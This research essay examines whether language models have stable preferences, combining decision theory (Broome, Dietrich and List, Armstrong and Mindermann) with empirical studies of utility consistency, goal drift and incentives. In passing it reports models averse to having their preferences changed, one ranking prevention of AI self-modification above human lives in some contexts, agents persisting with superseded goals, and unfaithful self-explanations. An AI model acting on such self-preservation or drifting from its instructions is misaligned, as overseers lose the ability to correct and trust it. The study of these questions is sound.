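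The training data don't show whether a model has one utility function for all prompts, because the people who supplied the data only compared answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions imply the same human preferences and the same best policy. They then use whichever function in each group is convenient. This is harmless for training a model, but the choice matters if we want to know whether the model has a single utility function, because that function would have to rank answers to different prompts, such as the article about Peru and the vlog about Japan.

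A model working on a long task does choose between some contexts. A coding agent can open an error log or ask the user a question, and its choice affects what it reads next. If we treat everything the agent writes during the task as one long answer to the opening prompt, the formula determines how the courses of action compare and leaves only the term for the opening prompt undetermined. The indeterminacy therefore mainly affects comparisons between separate conversations, such as the chess game and the poem.

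The formula also works for models that nobody trained with rewards. If two language models give some probability to the same answers, we can treat one as the reference and use the second equation to find a reward for which the other is the best policy. This reward describes how the two models differ, but it does not settle whether either of them wants anything.

### A prompt as a cause of preference

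A prompt can bring about a preference, or it can be part of what the preference is about. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains the difference with an example about age. Suppose the balance you want between comfort and excitement depends on how old you are. Let c be the amount of comfort in your life, e the amount of excitement and t your age. This function represents your preferences at each age:

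U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

At any given age we can multiply the whole function by 100/t without changing how it ranks combinations of comfort and excitement:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

For a life with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, U rises from 1.2 at age 20 to 1.5 at age 50, while V falls from 6 to 3 (using base-10 logarithms). Both functions represent the same preferences at every age, so neither change shows whether you like getting older. The semicolon before t marks age as a cause of your preferences, and the functions rank only combinations of comfort and excitement.

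This is very close to the problem with c(x). Broome allows us to rescale the utilities separately for each value of the cause, just as we can add a separate amount to the rewards for each prompt. A prompt that assigns a model the role of werewolf in a game of Werewolf causes it to favour some accusations over others. The model might also prefer being a werewolf to being a villager, but we couldn't learn that from its play, however many games we watched, because the software assigns the roles.

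A utility function of both prompt and answer can represent a single ranking if the model has preferences about prompts as well as answers. If prompts only cause the model's preferences, the function just combines separate rankings of answers into one formula.

If we ask the model whether it would rather write the article about Germany or the vlog about Japan, that question is a new prompt with its own c(x). To use the reply to compare the other two prompts, we have to assume that the model values the article as much when answering the question as it does when writing it.

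### When two outcomes are really different

Someone who wants to avoid the trivial utility function needs a rule for when a difference in context counts as a difference in outcome. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) argues that Humeans can't supply one. A Humean in this sense believes that no preference is irrational by itself, which is a separate claim from the Humean theory of motivation. A moderate Humean also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity, while an extreme Humean does not.

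Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument around Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and that there is nothing cowardly about staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. If we count these as two outcomes, his ranking is:

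1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Dividing the outcome this way removes the cycle. Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but Broome asks where such divisions would end, because if anyone may divide any outcome like this, nobody ever has cyclical preferences.

Broome suggests two possible rules. One counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other lets Maurice divide outcomes as finely as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless the difference makes a preference rational. Both rules imply that certain preferences are irrational taken by themselves, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

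Broome's rules give sensible results for language models. Articles and vlogs have different audiences, so a model can reasonably treat Germany in an article and Germany in a vlog as different outcomes. A flight is the same outcome whether the user calls it a "trip" or a "journey", so the booking model contradicts itself. But the rules depend on a view about what it is rational to care about. We accept Maurice's distinction because we know what it is like to not want to look cowardly. If a language model cared about the word "trip" for its own sake, it would be making a mistake under Broome's rules, whereas a Humean would say it had an odd taste.

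James Dreier defended the moderate Humean by asking whether Maurice cares about what he turned down. We can test this with a choice that nobody could offer him, between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. If he prefers staying at home, his preferences only seemed to form a cycle. Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, whose choices form the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing and would always rather go to the mountains than stay at home, but she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test, although her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes that everything relevant to the agent has already been described, and that we need a separate theory of how agents represent their options.

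Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can judge whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. Offered a medium slice and a small one, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. Adding a slice that the guest didn't take has reversed the choice between the other two, which no ranking of slices by size can explain. Both choices were right if the guest wanted as much cake as manners allow, but the second was a mistake if the guest was trying to eat as little as possible.

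The available options can also carry information. In a well-known example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. The diner takes the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak. Similarly, a language model might recommend a £5 gift when a user is considering £5 or £10, but a £10 gift when the options are £5, £10 or £20, because the longer list is evidence that the user expects to spend more. The model's beliefs about what the user expects to spend have changed, but its desire to recommend a suitable gift may be the same.

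### Contexts that change what matters, and contexts that matter

Dietrich and List try to explain such choices without treating every option as a different option in each context. They describe options by their *properties*, which come in three kinds. An option property belongs to the option in every context, such as a yoghurt being low in fat. A context property belongs to the situation, such as music playing in the shop. A relational property depends on both, such as a yoghurt being the cheapest on the shelf.

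In each context K, an agent cares about only some of the properties of its options. These *motivationally salient* properties form the set M(K). The agent sees each option as the bundle of salient properties it has, and chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest in a *fundamental preference relation*, a ranking of bundles that is the same in every context.

In two examples, a guest chooses from a fruit basket with two small apples and one big banana. Polite Pauline likes big fruit but cares more about not taking the last of any kind, so she takes an apple. Weak-willed William does the same until somebody adds a chocolate-covered pear. The smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners, and he takes the banana.

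In every context, Pauline cares whether a banana is the last one, which is a relational property. Dietrich and List call this *context-relatedness*, because facts about the context are among the things that motivate her. William also shows *context-variance*, because the chocolate changes which properties motivate him. Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects often involve context-variance and that following social norms often involves context-relatedness.

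We can apply both ideas to the model that writes articles and vlogs. Suppose, to simplify, that Germany is prominent in political news and Japan is known for its scenery. One explanation is that the model cares about politics when it writes a news article and about scenery when it writes a vlog:

M(news) = {political}, M(vlog) = {scenic}

The fundamental preference relation ranks having a salient property above lacking it. Context-variance means that different properties are salient in different contexts. Dietrich and List allow this only if the contexts differ in some context property, as they do here, since one is a news article and the other a vlog.

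The other explanation, context-relatedness, is that the model always cares whether the country suits the audience, which is a relational property. It ranks countries that suit the audience above those that don't, and M never changes.

Both explanations fit the original choices and also make predictions about countries we haven't yet offered the model. Suppose Belgium is prominent in political news and Norway is known for its scenery.

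| Context | Options | Prediction if salience changes | Prediction if audience fit always matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | Germany, Japan | Germany | Germany |
| Vlog script | Germany, Japan | Japan | Japan |
| News article | Belgium, Norway | Belgium | Belgium |
| Vlog script | Belgium, Norway | Norway | Norway |
| News article for a travel supplement | Belgium, Norway | Belgium | Norway |

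A utility function that assigned values only to Germany and Japan in each context would not cover the last three rows. The last row also distinguishes the two explanations, because readers of a travel supplement want scenery even though they are reading a newspaper.

We can predict Belgium in that row only if we assume that writing for a travel supplement doesn't itself change what the model cares about. Dietrich and List call this kind of prediction *courageous* and prove that it is accurate if the explanation that fits the observed contexts also fits the new ones, with the same context properties affecting salience. *Cautious* predictions cover only new contexts that offer the same bundles of properties as an observed one, and they are accurate if the agent's choices have some reason-based explanation across all the contexts.

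Whether the model's preferences change between the article and the vlog depends partly on how we describe them. Under either explanation, its ranking of Germany and Japan changes and its ranking of bundles stays the same. Dietrich and List note that we can describe the same choices as fixed preferences over options that the agent perceives differently, or as changing preferences over the same options.

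Dietrich and List's theory becomes as empty as the trivial utility function if it includes properties such as "being Germany in the news article that the model wrote at noon on Tuesday". An observer therefore has to decide which properties could plausibly matter before looking for an explanation. They reply that every science relies on such assumptions. When Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, Urbain Le Verrier saved the theory by supposing that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, existed. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit. Likewise, an observer of a language model can always save an explanation by adding another property, but should be able to say what else that property would affect.

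### How utilities that vary with circumstances hide beliefs

Putting the context into the outcome makes the model's beliefs harder to measure. An agent has *state-dependent utility* if it violates Savage's assumption by valuing the same prize differently in different states of the world.

Suppose a travel assistant is indifferent between a bet that gives its customer a £10 voucher if the 10:15 train is running and a bet that gives the same voucher if it isn't. If the assistant values the voucher equally in both cases, it must think the train is as likely to run as not. But if the customer can only spend the voucher easily in the train's café, the assistant might value it three times as much when the train runs. Then it must give the train only a 25% chance of running, because ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1.

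More bets would not help identify the agent's beliefs if we allowed the value of every prize to depend on the state. Expected utility adds up terms of the form p(s) × u(s, o), where s is a state and o an outcome. If we divide the probability of one state by three and multiply every utility in that state by three, the products stay the same. We must then raise the probabilities of the other states so that the total is still 1, and scale down the utilities in those states to match. The predicted choices are all the same as before, although the beliefs we attribute to the agent are quite different.

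Describing the prizes more fully, as we did with the umbrella, would help only if we found a prize that is worth the same in both states, and we can't tell from the choices whether we have found one.

Language models often have to guess what situation they are in. An assistant that receives the message "Leeds by noon, please" may not know whether the customer or an employer is paying. If it recommends the expensive train, it may think an employer is probably paying, or it may think this is unlikely but care more about serving business customers well. A utility function that includes the context allows both explanations. If utilities can vary freely with the situation, we therefore can't use a model's choices to test Premise 3, which denies that changes in belief explain the model's changing goals.

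### Separating what a model wants from how well it plans

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses what it most prefers. Real agents make mistakes, and an observer who allows for them has another problem identifying what the agent wants. If someone loses every game of chess, the observer can't tell from the losses alone whether they want to win but play very badly, or want to lose and are extremely good at it.

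Armstrong and Mindermann describe the problem using a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function, a compatible planner exists, because one planner ignores its reward function and always returns π. The policy therefore places no limit on what the agent might want. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy.

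A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and they argue that this makes matters worse. Any compatible pair contains enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But we can build three absurd pairs from the policy with only a few extra instructions:

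- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does

These pairs are therefore among the simplest available. A reasonable account of a person's biases and values would be more complicated. We could also reverse both halves of the reasonable account, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and plans to get as little of it as possible, and it would be about as simple as the original. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any pair could have a very short description.)

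The example about Germany, Japan and Peru is a small case of this problem. After training, the model chooses Japan and Peru for news articles a quarter of the time each. Reward A gives Japan one point more than Peru, and the frequencies are equal only because the reference model already had a habit of choosing Peru. An observer who saw only the frequencies would probably conclude that the trained model was indifferent between the two. If we assume a reference model that chose all three countries equally often, the formula gives Japan and Peru the same reward. To say what the trained model's goal is, we have to decide how much of its behaviour to attribute to habit.

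According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observers need to make assumptions about an agent's planner or reward, and they can't derive these assumptions from its behaviour. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. With language models, we usually assume that an agent's goal is what its instructions ask for and that departures from it are errors. On that assumption, the booking model's goal was a cheap booking and it planned badly. The assumption is sensible for a new product, but it would hide cases in which training had given a model some other goal.

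This result applies to inferences from behaviour alone. Evidence about a model's internal computation could favour one pair over another, if one part of the network represented a goal and another part searched for ways to reach it. Changing the model's abilities might also help. If we gave the losing chess player an hour for each move and it started to win, that would suggest it had wanted to win all along, unless the extra time had also changed its goal.

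### When the context-dependent function is informative

A utility function that includes the context can still be useful for predicting the model's choices in new contexts. For this purpose, the observer doesn't have to solve the planner problem completely, because compatible pairs imply the same behavior.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 15 countries in five contexts, including a news article and a vlog script, and found that the task affected the models' choices far more than paraphrasing the prompt did. Suppose we represent one model's answers to one of their questions, such as which country has cooler people, by giving each country a separate utility in each context. We would need 15 × 5 = 75 numbers. A sixth context would need another 15, which we couldn't infer from the first 75.

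Suppose two properties explain the answers, perhaps how rich and how exciting a country seems. Scoring each country on both takes 30 numbers, and giving each context a weight for each property takes another 10, for a total of 40. A sixth context adds only two numbers. We could estimate them from a few comparisons and then predict the answers for the rest of the 105 possible pairs of countries.

The saving is meaningful only if the observer chooses the properties before seeing the results. The observer can also easily test a function on contexts too similar to those used to build it. If the function was built using a news article, a second news article is a weak test, and a podcast or speech would be a better one.

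Even a successful function of this kind would not determine c(x). It would predict which country the model features in a podcast, but it would not imply that the model would rather make podcasts than write articles. To support such a claim, the observer would need tasks in which the model chooses what to work on and its choice affects what it does next.

If the two properties also predicted the model's choices in podcasts and speeches, its preferences between those properties would be stable enough for premise 1, even if its favourite country changed with every task. If the predictions failed, the 40 numbers would only summarise the choices the model had already made.

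## How stable the measured preferences of language models are

Premise 2 of the argument against applying the belief-desire model is that a language model's apparent goals change with its context. Researchers have tested a similar claim by asking models to choose between outcomes many thousands of times while varying the rest of the prompt.

The dispute over stability began when Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that coherent value systems had already emerged in large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

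Because sampling can change a model's answer, Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome x a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), instead of a single number. The chooser acts as if it draws one value from each curve and takes the outcome with the higher value. The probability that it picks x over y is then

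P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.36, while a horse has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances add up to 1, so the model should pick the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If the means were twice as far apart, it should do so about 88% of the time.

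Five hundred outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs. If a Thurstonian model fitted to a language model's choices between some of these pairs can predict its choices between others, the choices have some order. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions became more accurate as language models grew, and that preference cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) became rarer. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did.

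The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The gap between a lottery's measured utility and its expected utility shrank as model size increased, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as the chance that a particular party's candidate wins an election.

The researchers also tested whether models value some situations as means to others. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting situations and two possible endings. If one start gives a 70% chance of the good ending and the other gives 20%, and the endings are worth 1 and 0, the starts should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work lower the chance of promotion. This suggests that the models' rankings drew on what they had learned about causes and effects.

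Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is impressive if there are many paintings to choose from, but predictions based on the utilities would still have been wrong more than a third of the time.

Even an orderly set of choices can imply preferences that change over time. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum later, its choices closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, on which the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly. For example, an agent that divides any sum due in n months by 1 + 0.1n prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which it values at about $982. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at about $455 and $470 and prefers to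 wait for the larger one. As the payments approach, it will switch to preferring the $1,000, although the same formula describes its choices throughout.

Omohundro predicted that advanced agents would want to avoid changes to their preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues found a hint of this. They described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to such futures when the original preference was strong. But the models only answered "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues did not conclude from these answers that any model resists being changed.

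To test whether the models' utilities depended on the wording of the questions, researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the capitalisation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and relabelled the options. They also placed the questions after long extracts from software-engineering work. They present these checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose utilities stayed much the same. However, in every version the model was still answering a direct question about what it preferred, and the software extracts were unrelated to the choice that followed.

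### Asking the question inside a task

Trhlik and colleagues told a model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, let it reason for up to 768 tokens, and then had it pick A or B as part of the task. A neutral version contained only the question. They tested five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

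In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had five language models compare 15 countries on six traits in different contexts. Four of the traits were matters of opinion, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were matters of fact, such as which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices across ten pairs of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons.

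They ran two controls on Llama-3.3-70B, for which the figure was also 37%. Paraphrasing the prompt produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, produced one in 8 of 150 (5%). At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of tests will look positive when nothing has changed, and 30 independent tests will give three or more false positives about one time in five. The controls therefore give little reason to think that paraphrase or temperature had any effect, whereas the effect of the task was much too large to be chance.

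Every model also shifted in the same directions, favouring richer countries more than its own average in the neutral version and poorer countries more when writing a vlog. An observer could learn and use this pattern, as the weaker reading of premise 1 requires. The pattern also means that leaving out the task doesn't reveal what a model prefers in itself, because a bare question is another context with its own effects.

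But these answers probably do not express preferences. A person can judge that Japan has cooler people than Canada without wanting anything. Questions of fact have even less to do with desire, yet the context made a significant difference in 31% of comparisons on factual traits. Life expectancy in Kenya is the same whether one is writing for Reddit or for a teacher, so some of the effect must come from how the model recalls or reasons about facts in different kinds of writing.

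### How both sides can cite the same study

The second experiment is closer to a test of desire, because it repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes of the same kinds, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money, animals saved, and an AI avoiding shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model in each context and compared the rankings.

On average, the rankings in two contexts had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. We can see how both figures can be true from the formula for this correlation, in which d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes:

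ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If each of 50 outcomes moved four places in the ranking, Spearman's ρ would still be about 0.96 (Σd² = 50 × 16 = 800, so ρ = 1 − 4,800/124,950). The correlation stays high because nuclear war remains near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's disease near the top, even when the outcomes in between change places. The 60.8% figure is high partly because each outcome had ten chances to count, one for each pair of contexts. Across all outcomes and pairs, 21.9% of the individual tests were significant.

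Trhlik and colleagues also measured *exchange rates*, meaning how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated such rates by fitting the utility of saving N lives to the curve a ln N + b. If a is 1 for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that b is higher for Japan by ln 10, or about 2.3. Reducing this gap by 0.7 would halve the rate to five to one, so a modest change in utilities can greatly change the exchange rate.

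Trhlik and colleagues used a different measure, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This is a harsh test of stability because random error alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest, and the ratio is very sensitive when the utility in the denominator is near zero. If that utility moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio halves, though the model's ranking of outcomes may hardly have changed. The ratios in any two contexts typically differed by a smaller factor, 1.55.

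People can therefore cite the correlation of 0.96 as evidence that language models have stable values, or the 60.8% and the 2.47 as evidence against it. The answer for premise 2 depends on which choices an observer wants to predict. A model that prefers curing a disease to going into debt will probably still do so when writing a vlog, but its choice between two outcomes of similar value may well change, as people's choices do.

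Some of the unstable rankings were important ones, though. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given region, for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three contexts. Claude was the most sensitive to context in both experiments, and the small Llama model was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' findings about scale. A more capable model could be both more consistent within a context and better at distinguishing one kind of context from another.

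The main gap in the evidence, as Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge, is that their experiments don't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its beliefs about what the user expects. The problem is especially clear in the vlog condition, because a vlog script is written in the first person for the user to read aloud. When the model picks an outcome in that condition, it may be predicting what the user would say. If so, the shift counts against premise 3.

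### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares what models say in general with what they choose in particular cases. The researchers wrote 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each. Between the general question and the scenarios, the probability that a model followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

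Several of these shifts would not be inconsistent in a person. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five, but not into two. A person can consistently accept one death to save five and reject two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is not about the model's own preference.

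GPT-4.1's choice of partner in a role-play changed when Gu and colleagues changed the gender of its character. Playing a man called Peter, it chose a very attractive partner over one who earned more. Playing a woman called Kate with the same looks and income, it chose the higher earner. When the researchers asked why, its answer was about compatibility and did not mention gender. Its explanation was therefore a poor guide to what had caused the choice. But the model was playing a character, and may have been predicting what such a character would do.

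Cues about a purchase have similar effects on newer models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that every model tested chose a premium product more often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for use, on average more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248% compared with describing it as a normal purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest effect, raising them by 36%. The word "treat" indicates what the purchase is for, so a model with a fixed desire to choose suitably should respond to it. A gift card is much weaker evidence of what would be suitable, so its effect looks more like a framing effect.

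Developers have also begun to test their own models' preferences. In April 2026 Anthropic included such tests in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on how it tested the model. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of those tests, describes a comparison of 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. Across all the models compared, the best predictors of which task a model preferred were ratings of how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. If a few properties can predict choices among thousands of tasks, the preferences have enough structure for an observer to predict choices involving new tasks.

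Evidence on whether these preferences are stable is mixed. *Section 5*, a summary of the card's chapter on model welfare, reports that Mythos Preview's answers about itself were harder to change by nudging than those of earlier models. But according to Trhlik and colleagues, the card also showed that, on a narrow set of questions about welfare, choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. Both findings could be right, since a model might describe itself the same way to everyone and still choose differently for different people.

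### Whether a preferred outcome works as an incentive

A desire should dispose its bearer to bring about the preferred outcome, as well as settle answers to questions about what the bearer prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) describes the writing-competition experiment mentioned at the start, which tested this. The Thurstonian utilities fitted for the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, predicted 94% of held-out choices.

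The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models compared a piece written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which.

Pieces written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. Models did no better work when the prompt said 1,000 lives could be saved than when nothing was at stake.

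When the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well, the resulting pieces won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. This suggests that the models had not already been doing their best and that the judges could tell good work from bad. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped in 10 of the 28.

Another explanation is that the models did not believe the sponsor was real. A person who doubts that a prize exists won't work harder for it, even if they would like to win it. Zhou and Ackerman found some evidence against this explanation. When the prompt said the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse pieces, which won 40.5% of the time against pieces written with no outcome at stake. So what the prompt said about the sponsor could affect the work. But post-training teaches models to avoid helping with harm, and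 a model could react to a harmful request without believing that the sponsor was real.

The experiment counts against the view that the fitted utilities measure desires in Smith's sense, at least for these outcomes and tasks. The models may still have other desires. A model that wanted above all to do what the user asked would try harder when told to, whatever the sponsor's plans, much as a conscientious translator does equally good work for clients with different politics. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

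Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion with five older models. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, its motivation to do a task. The ratings were consistent when repeated, and in separate conversations the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.41.

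Those correlations don't show that motivation improved the work. Models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, which they would do badly whatever their motivation. Experiments that changed the prompt but not the task are better evidence. Telling a model that its effort was pointless made its work worse. Promising it $1,000 made it more likely to choose a task, but encouraging prompts did not consistently improve the work. A reward can therefore influence which option a model picks without making it try harder, and Nahum and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

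Games can test whether stated preferences carry over into action without anyone having to judge quality. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to models' answers to questions to predict what the same models would do in the last round of a game. The models have no later rounds to plan for, so bad planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models gained for themselves. Errors about the other player's gains and environmental outcomes varied with the game and the model.

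### Keeping a goal through a long task

The evidence so far has concerned separate prompts, but the Humean theory requires a desire to persist through obstacles to the same goal. Researchers who study *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, test something close to this.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage investments in a simulated stock market. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news stories that put pressure on it to maximise profit instead, but no instruction to change its goal. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

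When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply once the prompt added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions, which suggests that part of the drift came from how the agent interpreted its goal. A human fund manager asked to maximise profits might also become unsure what the job was after hearing from stakeholders who wanted greener investments. The most effective messages appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by explaining how a change would benefit pension funds. That fits a lasting desire to help combined with a new belief about how to do it, which is the kind of explanation that premise 3 rules out.

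Arike and colleagues had agents pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. The longer agents had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted from the main one. To find out why, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of a single repeated token. This caused much less drift in most cases, so the agents had not simply lost track of a distant instruction. Meaningless replies in the agent's own voice caused more drift than the repeated token, which the researchers took as suggestive evidence that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. In 240 runs that involved a change of goal, it never drifted in what it bought, though it sometimes failed to sell old stocks.

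Newer models did much better under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with the older GPT-4o-mini for comparison. They scored drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

so an agent with 80% of its budget in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero. By Smith's test, these agents had something that worked like a desire for profit, since it survived constant pressure to give it up.

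Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Some, such as Qwen3-235B, kept pursuing the wrong goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason first, usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. It is hard to say that such an agent has changed its goal, because keeping those stocks still served the old one. Some of these failures also came from misunderstanding the task. GPT-5-mini performed perfectly only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already held.

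The most revealing experiment let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its system prompt to an instruction to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did not reason first usually kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues count this persistence as drift because the agent departed from its current instructions. However, which agents were stable depends on the desire we attribute to them. The agents that switched were unstable if their desire was to make a profit, but stable if it was to follow the system prompt, in which case only their information about its contents changed.

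The same ambiguity arises when the system prompt and the user conflict. When the system prompt asked for profit and the user then asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning rarely did. An agent that sides with the user may have had a standing desire to do what the latest request asked, so it hasn't necessarily lost its goal. Menon and colleagues found that siding with the system prompt in this test poorly predicted resistance to drift, so whom an agent obeys and how firmly it sticks to a task seem to be partly separate.

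### Systematic and random failures

If an agent fails at a task, it may have been pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have been pursuing none consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by running models on the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its mean squared error, also 4, comes entirely from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

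One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This pattern arose partly because harder problems take longer, but it also held between long and short attempts at the same problem. Larger Qwen models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models made fewer mistakes, but a similar or larger share of those mistakes was random.

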